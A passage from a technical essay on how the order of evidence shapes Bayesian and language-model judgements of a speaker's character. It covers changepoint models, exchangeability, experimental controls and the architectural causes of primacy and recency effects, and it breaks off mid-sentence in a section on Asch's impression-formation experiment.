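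The order in which a Bayesian learns things never affects their final estimate. Suppose you read the pages of a transcript out of sequence, and each line has its turn number. You reach the same estimate whether you learn first that turn 1 was curt or that turn 3 was courteous, because you end up knowing both facts. But the order in which the speaker said the lines can matter. A language model usually can't separate these two orders, since a line's place in the context is its main evidence of when the speaker said it.

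### Speakers who change

Two people may share an account, or a patient customer may run out of patience. A changepoint is a moment at which the speaker, or the speaker's character, changes. To add changepoints to the Warm and Hostile example, suppose that between any two turns the speaker switches to the other character with probability $c$. If $p$ is the probability of Warm after the latest line, then before the next line it is

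$$p' = (1-c)\,p + c\,(1-p)$$

The first term is the probability that the speaker was Warm and stayed Warm, and the second is the probability that the speaker was Hostile and switched to Warm. The reader then applies Bayes' rule to the next line. With $c = 0.1$ the formula becomes $p' = 0.1 + 0.8p$, which moves every estimate a fifth of the way to 0.5.

| Order of lines | After line 1 | Before line 2 | After line 2 | Before line 3 | After line 3 |
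|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| courteous, courteous, curt | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.776 | 0.720 | 0.46 |
| courteous, curt, courteous | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.365 | 0.392 | 0.56 |
| curt, courteous, courteous | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.462 | 0.469 | 0.64 |

Without change, every order ends at 0.57. With it, an exact Bayesian shows a recency effect of 18 percentage points.

In log-odds, the step between turns is

$$L' = \log \frac{(1-c)\,e^{L} + c}{c\,e^{L} + (1-c)}$$

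Near even odds, this multiplies $L$ by $1 - 2c$, here 0.8. Stronger beliefs shrink by a larger proportion, because $L'$ can never exceed $\log\frac{1-c}{c}$. A reader who allows a 10% chance of change therefore never enters a turn more than 90% sure of the speaker. After a very long run of courteous lines, two curt ones lower this reader's probability of Warm from 0.90 to 0.32. The same two lines would barely change the belief of a reader who had ruled out change.

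People show order effects like this even when the order is random. Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, reanalysed an experiment in which participants pressed one button for a small "o" and another for a large "O". The participants were faster when a stimulus continued a recent run of repetitions or alternations, and slower when it broke the run. Yu and Cohen compared two Bayesian explanations. In the fixed belief model, the participant thinks that repetitions have some unknown but constant probability $q$. In the dynamic belief model, $q$ survives from one trial to the next with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise takes a new value from a prior $p_0$:

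$$p(q_t = q \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) = \alpha\, p(q_{t-1} = q \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) + (1-\alpha)\, p_0(q)$$

This is the same kind of step as in the table, where a 10% chance of switching is equivalent to a 20% chance of redrawing the character at even odds.

Runs mattered just as much in the second half of a session as in the first. The dynamic model predicts this, whereas the fixed model predicts that runs will matter much less once the participant has plenty of data. The dynamic model fitted the data well with $\alpha = 0.77$, as if participants believed that $q$ changed about every four trials. That belief is wrong about this experiment, but it's reasonable for someone used to a world in which things persist for a while and then change.

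Yu and Cohen also showed that a much simpler rule approximates the dynamic model. It weights each past observation by $\beta^j$, where $j$ is its age in trials and $\beta \approx \frac{2}{3}\alpha$. Gupta and colleagues fitted almost the same form of forgetting to language models' predictions of coin flips, so the rule can convert their forgetting factors into the rates of change that would justify them. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2's factor of 0.31 would be rational if the coin were replaced on roughly every second flip, and the instruction-tuned Llama's 0.47 if it were replaced on nearly every third. The coin in that experiment changed once in 100 flips. The rule is rough (at $\alpha = 0.77$ it gives 0.51, against a best fit of 0.57), but its error is too small to explain the difference.

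The rational reading of the human data is also open to doubt. Yu and Cohen show that an observer can learn the rate of change from the observations alone. Over 1,560 random trials, participants who did so should have learned that runs predict nothing, and the effect should have faded. *Resource-Rational Account of Sequential Effects in Human Prediction* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira, 2022) proposes that the effects come from limited cognitive resources instead of adaptation to change. According to the journal eLife's assessment of the paper, new data favour the version in which precise beliefs take more cognitive resources to hold.

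The same ambiguity affects experiments on language models in which the source does change. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, showed models 100 rolls of a die whose favoured face changed at roll 51, and 100 numbers whose mean moved from 2 to −2 at the same point. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters behaved like a Bayesian who shrinks old log-odds by a constant factor before each update. But the prompts never stated how likely a change was, so the results don't show whether the models believed the source could change or simply forgot old evidence. Long runs could help to distinguish these explanations. After many courteous lines, a reader who discounts by a constant factor of 0.8 becomes 97% sure of Warm, while the changepoint reader becomes 90% sure.

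Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, have better evidence that a model responds to change as such. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand numbers with mean 300, followed by numbers with mean 700. A Bayesian who had ruled out change would average everything, and after 100 of the new numbers would still predict about 336. The model's mean moved to 700 far faster than that, while its spread first widened and then took about 300 numbers to settle, as one would expect of a reader unsure what had happened. When the source alternated between two distributions every thousand numbers, the model adapted faster at each switch. That looks like learning about the rate of change, though the model could also have been recognising a distribution it had seen before. (A good Bayesian would do both.)

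Models sometimes react more slowly. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), they adjusted later than people when the rewards in a gambling task drifted. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), when the rules reversed, both models and people sometimes switched after one error and sometimes relearned slowly.

Learning how changeable a source is can also take a lot of text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that models can infer both the structure of a process with hidden, changing states and its current state, but their predictions took 5,000–10,000 tokens to converge. Many conversations are shorter than that, and in those the model's prior assumptions about change probably matter more than anything the speaker does.

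### Lines that depend on earlier lines

Now suppose the speaker's character is fixed, but half the time they repeat the manner of their previous line, whatever their character. The rest of the time they choose a manner afresh, with the usual probabilities.

| Previous line → next line | Probability if Warm | Probability if Hostile | Odds of Warm multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| courteous → courteous | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
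| courteous → curt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| curt → courteous | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| curt → curt | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

A repeated courteous line is weak evidence because either character might have produced it out of habit, but a line that breaks the habit keeps its full weight. If the curt line comes first or last, the odds for Warm are 2 × 1.29 × 1/3 = 0.86, a probability of 0.46. If it comes in the middle, the second courteous line no longer repeats the line before it and counts fully, so the odds are 2 × 1/3 × 2 = 1.33, a probability of 0.57.

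This order effect favours neither end. The basic experiment, which compares the curt line in first and last place, would miss it completely.

Some reorderings still shouldn't change the inference. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, call a sequence partially exchangeable if any two orderings of it with the same starting state and the same number of each transition are equally probable. They proved that a process that keeps returning to its starting state is partially exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains, in which each item depends only on the one before. The hidden persona is then a set of probabilities for moving from one kind of line to the next. Conversations are finite, but Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, showed that any stretch of a finite partially exchangeable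 sequence is nearly such a mixture, provided that the sequence's statistics don't vary over time.

Four lines can distinguish habit from change. "Courteous, courteous, curt, courteous" and "courteous, curt, courteous, courteous" start the same way and contain the same three transitions. A reader who allows for habit gives a probability of 0.63 after either sequence. A reader who allows a 10% chance of change gives 0.64 after the first and 0.71 after the second, where the curt line is older.

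Exchangeability also depends on the size of the pieces. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) points out that text is not exchangeable at the level of syntax, but that its topics depend little on word order. The researchers trained a small transformer on artificial documents whose words came in random order, then used a simple classifier to read each document's main topic from the network's internal state. The classifier was right for 71–83% of documents, compared with 80–87% for a statistical method built for this kind of data. They could also recover topics from GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT on natural text, which is only roughly exchangeable. The paper uses "partially exchangeable" in another sense, for items that can trade places within a group but not between groups. In a dialogue, that would allow shuffling the user's lines among the user's turns.

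Whole lines can sometimes be reordered without harm, even in an argument. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of written reasoning before a model extracted an answer from it, and two large models lost no accuracy on one science benchmark. But extracting an answer is easier than judging a speaker, because a single line may contain the answer. A persona resembles a topic to the extent that it appears in vocabulary and tone, but shuffling destroys the evidence in how a speaker reacts to what came before.

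### Order as evidence about character

Some characters are defined by a pattern of behavior over time. Suppose a third character, the Concealer, joins Warm and Hostile. The Concealer is courteous with probability 0.9 in each of the first two lines and curt with probability 0.9 in the last. The Concealer has a prior of 0.1, and the others have 0.45 each. After courteous, courteous, curt, the probability of the Concealer rises to 0.42. After curt, courteous, courteous, it falls below 0.01. The shift to curtness is not a changepoint, because the Concealer's character stays the same throughout, but a reader who ignored the order could not detect such a person.

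How a model should read a system prompt also depends on where the prompt appears. "Answer bluntly" is an instruction at the top of the context, but it may be only quoted text in an email that the user pastes in later. A model that treated the two the same way would be less useful, even though its inferences would be more exchangeable.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chlon and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses information about the order of its demonstrations. They kept the words and the weights of Qwen2.5-7B fixed but restarted the position numbers in every demonstration, so the model could no longer use those numbers to tell which demonstration came first. On a prediction task where order was arbitrary, this reduced the variance due to order about 21-fold and made predictions only slightly worse. On another task, where the first demonstration had a special meaning,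 the average loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66, which means the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 0.88 to 0.52.

### When early evidence deserves more weight

Changepoints give recent evidence more weight only if the question is about the speaker now. If the question is what the speaker was like at the start, the two values swap, with 0.64 for "courteous, courteous, curt" and 0.46 for "curt, courteous, courteous". An experimenter who asks a model "what is this person like?" doesn't specify which time is meant, so a primacy effect may only mean that the model answered about the start.

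Early lines should also get more weight when later ones are partly copies of them. If the speaker in the habit example is courteous four times, the first line doubles the odds of Warm, and each of the others multiplies them by only 1.29. The total is 4.25, compared with 16 for four independent lines. Something similar could apply to a model's own replies, since the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context, and this matters for judging whether persona drift is reasonable. Some early lines should get less weight, such as polite greetings, which are weak evidence of character because nearly everyone opens with one.

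None of this obviously justifies a primacy effect in judging fixed facts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with neutral padding in the other places. In four models, the evidence shifted the stated belief more when it came first. Expecting the truth to change over time can't explain this, because a scientific claim doesn't become less true from one list item to the next. But a model could have learned that writers put their best evidence first.

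Shuffling the items makes their order uninformative, but a model that hasn't been told about the shuffle might reasonably treat the order as evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reordered conflicting evidence at random and found that the first item still dominated. For one type of conflict, it accounted for 59% of the total influence in Llama 3.1 8B and 55% in GPT-OSS-20B.

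### Fair tests

A fair test therefore includes a statement of how the order arose, most simply that someone shuffled the lines at random. A uniformly random shuffle makes every order of the same lines equally probable, so the sequence is exchangeable and its order holds no evidence about the speaker, even if changes of character, habits or concealment shaped the original conversation. Any remaining order effect is then an error, provided that the model interprets the statement correctly and treats it as true.

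A second version keeps the lines in their original order and varies the stated chance that the speaker changes between turns. An exact Bayesian who believed each statement would answer as follows:

| Stated chance of change | Curt line last | Curt line first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
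| 50% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

If the model's order effect grows with the stated chance that the speaker changes, and vanishes when that chance is zero, it probably comes from reasoning about change. An effect of constant size would suggest a fixed habit of reading. Doubt about the prompt justifies only a small order effect. For example, a reader who is told that the speaker never changes, but gives a 10% probability to the chance of change being 10% per turn, should show an order effect of only about 0.02.

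Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, did something close to this with small transformers trained for the purpose. Each network read 30 numerical examples whose underlying rule changed once, somewhere between the 10th and the 20th. Some networks received the exact changepoint through their position encodings, and others had only the range. The best predictor for a reader who doesn't know the changepoint is

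$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, m_k(t)$$

where $m_k(t)$ is the prediction if the change came after example $k$, and $\alpha_k(t)$ is the probability of that given the data so far. Networks that knew only the range tracked this predictor closely. Those that knew the changepoint in advance were more accurate before it, since they didn't need to hedge. When the new rule was roughly the old one with its sign reversed, the informed network used the old examples to predict the new ones instead of discarding them. So transformers can learn to let order matter exactly as much as it should. It doesn't follow that a chatbot does so when a prompt describes the chance of change in words.

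Another approach is to use a task whose rules determine how much each piece of evidence should count. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models one letter per turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Every occurrence should count equally, even if the world is changing. When the models answered directly, they gave far more weight to the last letters, but when they reasoned in writing first, they weighted the letters almost evenly. Over ten games with feedback on whether each answer was right, the recency effect in direct answers grew stronger and the models became more confident. A Bayesian learning the task would have moved towards equal weights. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, by Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), players look for the one button of four that favours red. That button stays the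 same throughout each game, so a real change can't justify forgetting earlier evidence there either.

Without commitments like these, nothing could refute the Bayesian hypothesis. Any model's predictions multiply out to a probability for every possible sequence, and a reader who was certain of that distribution would make the same predictions. Even the half-and-half rule, which favors recent evidence, is exact for a coin whose next flip depends on its recent flips in that way. Defenders of the hypothesis can therefore explain any order effect by choosing a suitable prior after seeing the data. To make a testable claim, they have to fix the prior beforehand, or at least predict how the order effect will change when the prompt changes what the model should believe. They should also accept one test that works for every prior, in which the experimenter labels each line with its turn number, lists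 the lines in different orders, tells the model that the listing order is random, and checks whether its answer stays the same.

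## How large primacy and recency are, and what causes them

A model's answer can change between two prompts for reasons other than order. For example, the model may be biased toward one of the answer words, or its answers may vary from run to run. An experimenter has to remove these influences before measuring the size of primacy or recency effects.

### Separating order from other influences

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small open model Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that disagreed. One recommended Agile, say, and the other Waterfall. In the main comparison, one document carried the label of an official guideline and the other that of a recent team update. Fitch measured $e$, the model's log-odds of answering Waterfall instead of Agile, in four arrangements:

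| | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | guideline: Agile | update: Waterfall |
| $e_2$ | update: Waterfall | guideline: Agile |
| $e_3$ | guideline: Waterfall | update: Agile |
| $e_4$ | update: Agile | guideline: Waterfall |

Three averages then separate the influences:

$$\text{word} = \tfrac{e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4}{4}, \qquad \text{source} = \tfrac{e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4}{4}, \qquad \text{position} = \tfrac{e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4}{4}$$

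Waterfall comes last in $e_1$ and $e_4$, so a positive position effect is recency and a negative one is primacy. The remaining combination, $(e_1-e_2+e_3-e_4)/4$, should be near zero, and a large value means the design failed to control for something.

Suppose a model leans towards the word Waterfall by 1 nat (a unit of natural log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72), towards the update by 1 nat, and towards whatever comes first by 0.3. The four measurements are then 1.7, 2.3, 0.3 and −0.3. An experimenter who only swapped the order of the documents would have just the first two, $e_1$ and $e_2$. Half their difference gives the right position effect, −0.3, but their average is 2 nats, twice the true effect of the source label. So swapping alone can detect primacy in this example, but can't show how large it is relative to the influence of the source. In Fitch's pilot runs without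 full counterbalancing, word preference produced a spurious swing of 1.58 nats.

These averages measure distance from a neutral midpoint, so moving a word from second place to first changes its log-odds by twice the average.

Measuring order effects requires a separate control for randomness in the model's answers. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) audited 18 models that read both text and images. They asked each question in six versions, shuffling the order of the answer options, passages, documents or images, and counted a flip if the six answers were not all the same. Averaged over the models, flip rates ranged from 24% for sets of images to 50% for mixtures of text and images. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped on 13.4% of questions.

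Some of these flips would have happened anyway. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable word, a commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also sent one ordering six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate:

| Material reordered | Model | Six orderings | Same prompt six times | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
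| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Medical text passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| Medical text passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

Repetition alone produced 30% to 71% of the flip rate in these tests. The researchers ran this control at temperature 0 only on the two Gemini models, so the other commercial models' flip rates contain an unknown amount of noise. They ran the twelve open models on their own hardware and always took the most probable word, so those flip rates should contain little noise.

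They also discarded questions that refer to an image by its position, since the right answer to "what is in the second image?" changes when the images are reordered. This removed 52 of 70 questions in one dataset.

The change in log-odds gives the size and direction of an order effect, but the flip rate doesn't. A model that assigns its answer a 90% probability flips only if reordering lowers the answer's log-odds by more than 2.2 nats, while a model at 52% flips after a drop of 0.08. More capable models flipped much less often in the audit (the rank correlation was about −0.95), but part of the reason may be that they assigned their answers higher probabilities.

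### Order effects in short prompts

Fitch found primacy in all ten versions of the experiment, which used 13 pairs of words and varied the headings and sentences around them. The half-effects ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 nats. The full effect of moving a word from second place to first is twice as large, and it multiplied the word's odds by 1.4 to 5.9, though the disagreement between the documents stayed the same.

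The effect was largest when the headings were neutral and the two documents were identical except for the recommended word. It was smallest when the headings named the sources and the sentences differed. Under neutral headings, removing a repeated phrase such as "is Agile" made primacy 0.40 nats stronger, which is evidence against the explanation that the phrase prompts the model to mechanically copy the word after "is". Repetition of whole sentences predicted the effect better, although Fitch notes that estimates for differently worded documents were also averaged over swapping the wording between documents, which could itself have lowered them.

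Source labels mattered more than position. In the cleanest comparison, the source had a half-effect of 1.05 nats and position had one of 0.27, a ratio of about four to one. Switching the source changed the odds by a factor of 8.2, and switching the position by a factor of 1.7. Restoring the repeated phrase lowered the ratio to about 2.5, so the four-to-one figure is specific to one prompt.

Gemma favoured the source labelled as a recent update, but it also favoured whichever document it read first. The primacy effect is therefore hard to explain as reasoning about change, which would produce recency. These results come from one small model giving one-word answers to questions about project management, and other models differ even in the direction of the effect.

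*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* compares the effect of evidence order across models. For 768 hypotheses from three areas of biology, the researchers took a model's log-odds with one strong piece of evidence listed first and subtracted its average log-odds with the same evidence listed fourth, seventh or tenth. Ibis0 in the table is the open model Qwen3 after further training to give accurate probabilities on such questions. Its classifier version outputs a number without writing any text. The paper's figures are in decibans, converted here to nats.

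| Model | Advantage of first place (nats) | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +0.23 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.16 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.04 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.06 | 0.94 |

Even the largest of these effects is smaller than Gemma's smallest full swing, 0.34 nats. Apart from the difference in models, the likely reason is that Fitch's documents contradicted each other, so giving more weight to one meant giving less to the other, whereas the biological evidence had only neutral padding around it. A conversation in which a speaker is sometimes courteous and sometimes curt is more like Fitch's case.

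Written reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by about 0.1 nats in both Qwen3 and Ibis0, which left Ibis0 with a slight bias towards later positions. Reasoning shifted weight towards later evidence in both models, and this reduces bias only in a model that initially gives more weight to early evidence.

In Ibis0 without reasoning, evidence in the first and last of the four places moved the belief equally, and more than evidence in the middle. Comparing only first with last would have shown no order effect, so the basic experiment should also include the order with the curt line in the middle.

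### Weighing evidence over many rounds

In the four-button game of Guiomar and colleagues, evidence arrives bit by bit, as it does in a conversation. In each of 2 to 15 rounds, the player presses a button and sees red or green. The biased button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds. After the last round, the player names the button they think is biased.

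Forty-six people played 100 games each. Twenty-eight models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played at least 1,400 games each, and eight of them did so at both low and high reasoning effort. The best possible strategy finds the button in 68% of games. People found it in 61%, and guessing would find it in 25%.

Each red raises the log-odds that its button is the biased one by $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, and each green lowers them by $\log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$, so a green cancels nearly three reds. An exact player adds these amounts up with equal weight. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a player whose memory after round $t$ is a weighted sum of the evidence $\Delta h_u$ from each round $u$:

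$$h_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t} w_{t,u}\,\Delta h_u, \qquad w_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \beta > 0 \\ 1 & \beta = 0 \\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \beta < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0$, every round counts equally. A positive $\beta$ gives what they call forgetful memory, in which the latest round counts in full and each earlier one counts less. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips gives the same weights when $\gamma = e^{-\beta}$, so the instruction-tuned Llama's $\gamma$ of 0.47 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.76. A negative $\beta$ gives stubborn memory, in which the first round counts in full and each later one counts less.

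The best players, human and artificial, had values of $\beta$ close to zero. Weaker models often had extreme values in either direction. In three cases $\beta$ was below −1, which means the second round counted less than 37% as much as the first. High reasoning effort usually moved $\beta$ towards zero and improved performance. At high effort, models lost 2.9 percentage points on average by drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence they had collected, compared with 5.8 for people. The models were still worse than people at choosing which button to press.

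The weaker models' main problem was that they barely used the evidence in their final choice, rather than the order in which they saw it. The fitted player has another parameter, $\kappa_f$, for how strongly memory determines the final choice. At zero, the player ignores the evidence. This parameter explained 63% of the variation between models in how much they lost at the final choice, and weak models had values near zero. $\beta$ is difficult to estimate for a model that barely uses the evidence, so some of the extreme $\beta$ values may mean little. In 19 open models, the type of training predicted success well, but training, architecture and size together explained only 22% of the variation in $\beta$.

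The formula's weights can only rise or fall from the first round to the last, so it can't represent a model that favours both ends, as Ibis0 did. Fitting the formula to such a model might give a $\beta$ near zero.

#### One game at two levels of effort

Guiomar and colleagues also show the same 15 rounds to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at both levels of effort. The last three columns of the table show the memory formula's results for these rounds, with illustrative values of $\beta = \pm 1$ that were not fitted to the model.

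| Button | Results (round) | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = -1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red (7, 12, 14), green (15) | **0.44** | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| B | green (3), red (13) | 0.14 | 0.16 | **0.33** |
| C | red (1, 2, 5, 6, 10), green (8, 11) | 0.29 | **0.45** | 0.29 |
| D | green (4), red (9) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

From the same evidence, an exact player correctly picks A as the biased button, while a stubborn player picks C and a forgetful one picks B. The exact player has C ahead after round 10, with a probability of 0.62, but C's second green, in round 11, puts A ahead at 0.58.

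At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote that C had come up twice, both times red, and answered C. This count covers the first two rounds but omits the five later results for C. At high effort, the model listed all 15 rounds, counted the colours for each button and answered A.

The high-effort method weighted early and late rounds equally, but it wasn't Bayesian. The model compared the proportions of reds, which were 3/4 for A and 5/7 for C. By that rule, a button that showed one red would rank above a button that showed eight reds and one green, although the second is about 12 times more likely to be the biased one.

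The model's activations followed its answers. At high effort, they moved in round 12 away from the region typical of choosing C, and from round 14 they settled near the region for A. At low effort, they stayed near the region for C. These results come from a single game, and the researchers didn't intervene on the activations to see whether they caused the answers.

More reasoning also helped in the audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, at least on hard questions. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning allowance from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens cut its flip rate on the medical text passages from 41% to 28%. On an easier benchmark, the rate stayed about the same.

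### Missing a line or underweighting it

A model can give a line too little weight in two ways. It may fail to retrieve the line, or it may retrieve the line but underweight it. Both can produce almost the same average estimate. Suppose a conversation has two courteous lines and a curt one, and a model misses the curt line half the time but otherwise weighs it correctly. Warm's probability is 0.80 when the model misses the line and 0.571 when it doesn't, which averages 0.69. A second model that always retrieves the curt line but gives it half weight produces 0.70 every time. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs the spread of answers over many similar conversations, because only the first model's estimates fall into two groups.

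Most research on long contexts has tested retrieval. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes an early example, in which researchers hid a passkey in a long text and found that models often failed to return it when it was buried deep inside. The best-known result is from 2023, when Liu and colleagues gave models long inputs with the relevant information in different places. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reports that the models did best when the information was at the beginning or the end, and much worse when it was in between. This pattern is called "lost in the middle", after the title of Liu and colleagues' paper.

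More recent measurements are less uniform. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long documents, reproduces the pattern in tasks about words and paragraphs. But when the task was to restore a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle of the document. The researchers attribute this to shallow cues such as overlapping words, not to better understanding of the middle, so accuracy at a given position doesn't measure retrieval alone.

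*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the direction of the bias also depends on the model and that its shape changes with the length of the context. It also cites a 2025 finding that the bias is marginal in practical systems that retrieve documents and place them in the context. In those systems, misleading passages also appear at the start and end of the context, so the bias helps wrong answers as well as right ones.

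Retrieval failure is unlikely to explain Fitch's results, since the prompts contained only two short documents. Gemma presumably had access to both and gave the second too little weight. The low-effort answer from gpt-oss-20b is harder to classify. The model listed all 15 results at high effort, so it could retrieve them, but its low-effort reasoning mentioned only two. Asking a model to quote a curt line therefore shows that it can retrieve the line, but not whether it used the line when judging the speaker.

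### Causal masking and position encodings

Part of the explanation lies in how transformers read. Under a causal mask, each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but never on later ones. Treat the three lines of the worked example as three tokens, and suppose that each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. After one layer, the third token contains equal parts of all three lines. But the second token contains only lines 1 and 2, and the first contains only line 1. When the third token averages these mixtures in the next layer, line 1 gets counted three times, line 2 twice and line 3 once:

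| Layers | Share of line 1 | Share of line 2 | Share of line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Primacy appears here even though no layer prefers any position. Real networks show less of it because each token also carries its own content forward from layer to layer, and because trained attention isn't spread evenly across tokens. However, trained transformers develop attention sinks, where many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is.

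Position encodings can favor recent tokens instead. A relative encoding makes the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. If the attention score falls by a fixed amount with each token of distance, the attention weight falls exponentially, as in the memory formula with a positive $\beta$. Combined with the advantage that the mask gives early tokens, this can produce a U-shaped curve. The curve isn't inevitable, since the small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained on coin flips learned to ignore order almost completely even with position encodings.

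### What training asks a model to remember

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether the demands of the training data could produce the U-shape. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 words. In one task, free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In another, running span, it had to reproduce only the last $n$ words, with $n$ chosen at random from 1 to 7. The last word is therefore always part of the answer, while the seventh from the end is needed only one time in seven if each value of $n$ is equally likely.

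Running span produced recency, which the task rewards. Free recall produced primacy, even though every word mattered equally. The models recalled nearly all the words but tended to start from the beginning of the list. When Salvatore and colleagues trained the models on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the ends of the list better than the middle. Llama's recall remained almost perfect, but the model now started from either end. A task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which the model filled in missing stretches of a sequence, produced similar curves.

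This makes recency in deployed models less surprising. Nearby text is usually the best guide to the next word, so training rewards attention to it. But a line from 50 turns ago may reveal just as much about a speaker's character as a recent one, so the weighting of text that best predicts the next word isn't necessarily the best for estimating character.

Salvatore and colleagues tested two other kinds of network on free recall to find the source of primacy. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, showed none. They conclude that primacy requires both one-way processing and a task that demands remembering the whole list. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

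They also disabled the layers with strong attention sinks. This removed the U-shape in the GPT-2 models and barely affected running span. But disabling whole layers is a blunt intervention, and free recall got worse across the entire list. In these transformers, sinks seem to support memory for the whole list, including its beginning.

### Primacy without attention

Attention isn't necessary for a U-shape. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, studied a type of language model that has none. Mamba reads one token at a time and keeps a running state, made up of many channels. In simplified form, each channel updates by

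$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $B_t$ controls how much of it enters the state, and $A_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state survives. They gave two Mamba models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, lists of up to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked for the last word of one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements near the beginning and the end.

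Recency follows from the update rule, because earlier inputs have been multiplied by $A_t$ more times. After 100 steps, about 0.003% of an input remains if $A_t$ is always 0.9, and 37% remains if it is always 0.99. Adding random words between the list and the question reduced accuracy, especially for the most recent statements, as expected from this decay.

To study primacy, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that retain information for a very long time. In the larger model, these were concentrated in a few layers. When they stopped these channels from carrying the first statement forward, recall of it fell sharply, while doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the long-retention channels carry early information.

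But slow forgetting can't explain the whole U-shape. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ were constant, every channel would give a later input at least as much weight as an earlier one, and so would any sum of channels with positive weights. Such a model could remember the first statement well, but not better than the middle ones. In Mamba, both quantities depend on the input, so the model can store some items more strongly or forget them faster. The starting state also matters, since filling it with random values instead of zeros in one layer improved recall of the middle items.

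The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to the input-dependent gates, which discard earlier information faster when the input is repetitive. Primacy in Gemma, a transformer, was also strongest when the competing documents had identical wording. An experiment on speakers may therefore find a larger order effect than natural conversation would produce if all its lines are built from one template.

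## Order effects when a model judges another person

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch published what became the standard experiment on order effects in judging people. Students heard a short list of traits and then described the person who had them. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The students who heard "intelligent" first formed a more favourable impression of the person, which is a primacy effect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a platform that reruns classic psychology experiments on language models, lists group sizes of 34 and 24 for this experiment, and 46 and 53 for a second one like it.

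Asch thought that the early words change the meaning of the later ones. "Critical" suggests good judgement in an intelligent person and fault-finding in an envious one. In the 1960s Norman Anderson offered a simpler explanation: the words keep their meaning, but people pay less attention to each successive one. In Anderson's model, the impression $R$ is a weighted average,

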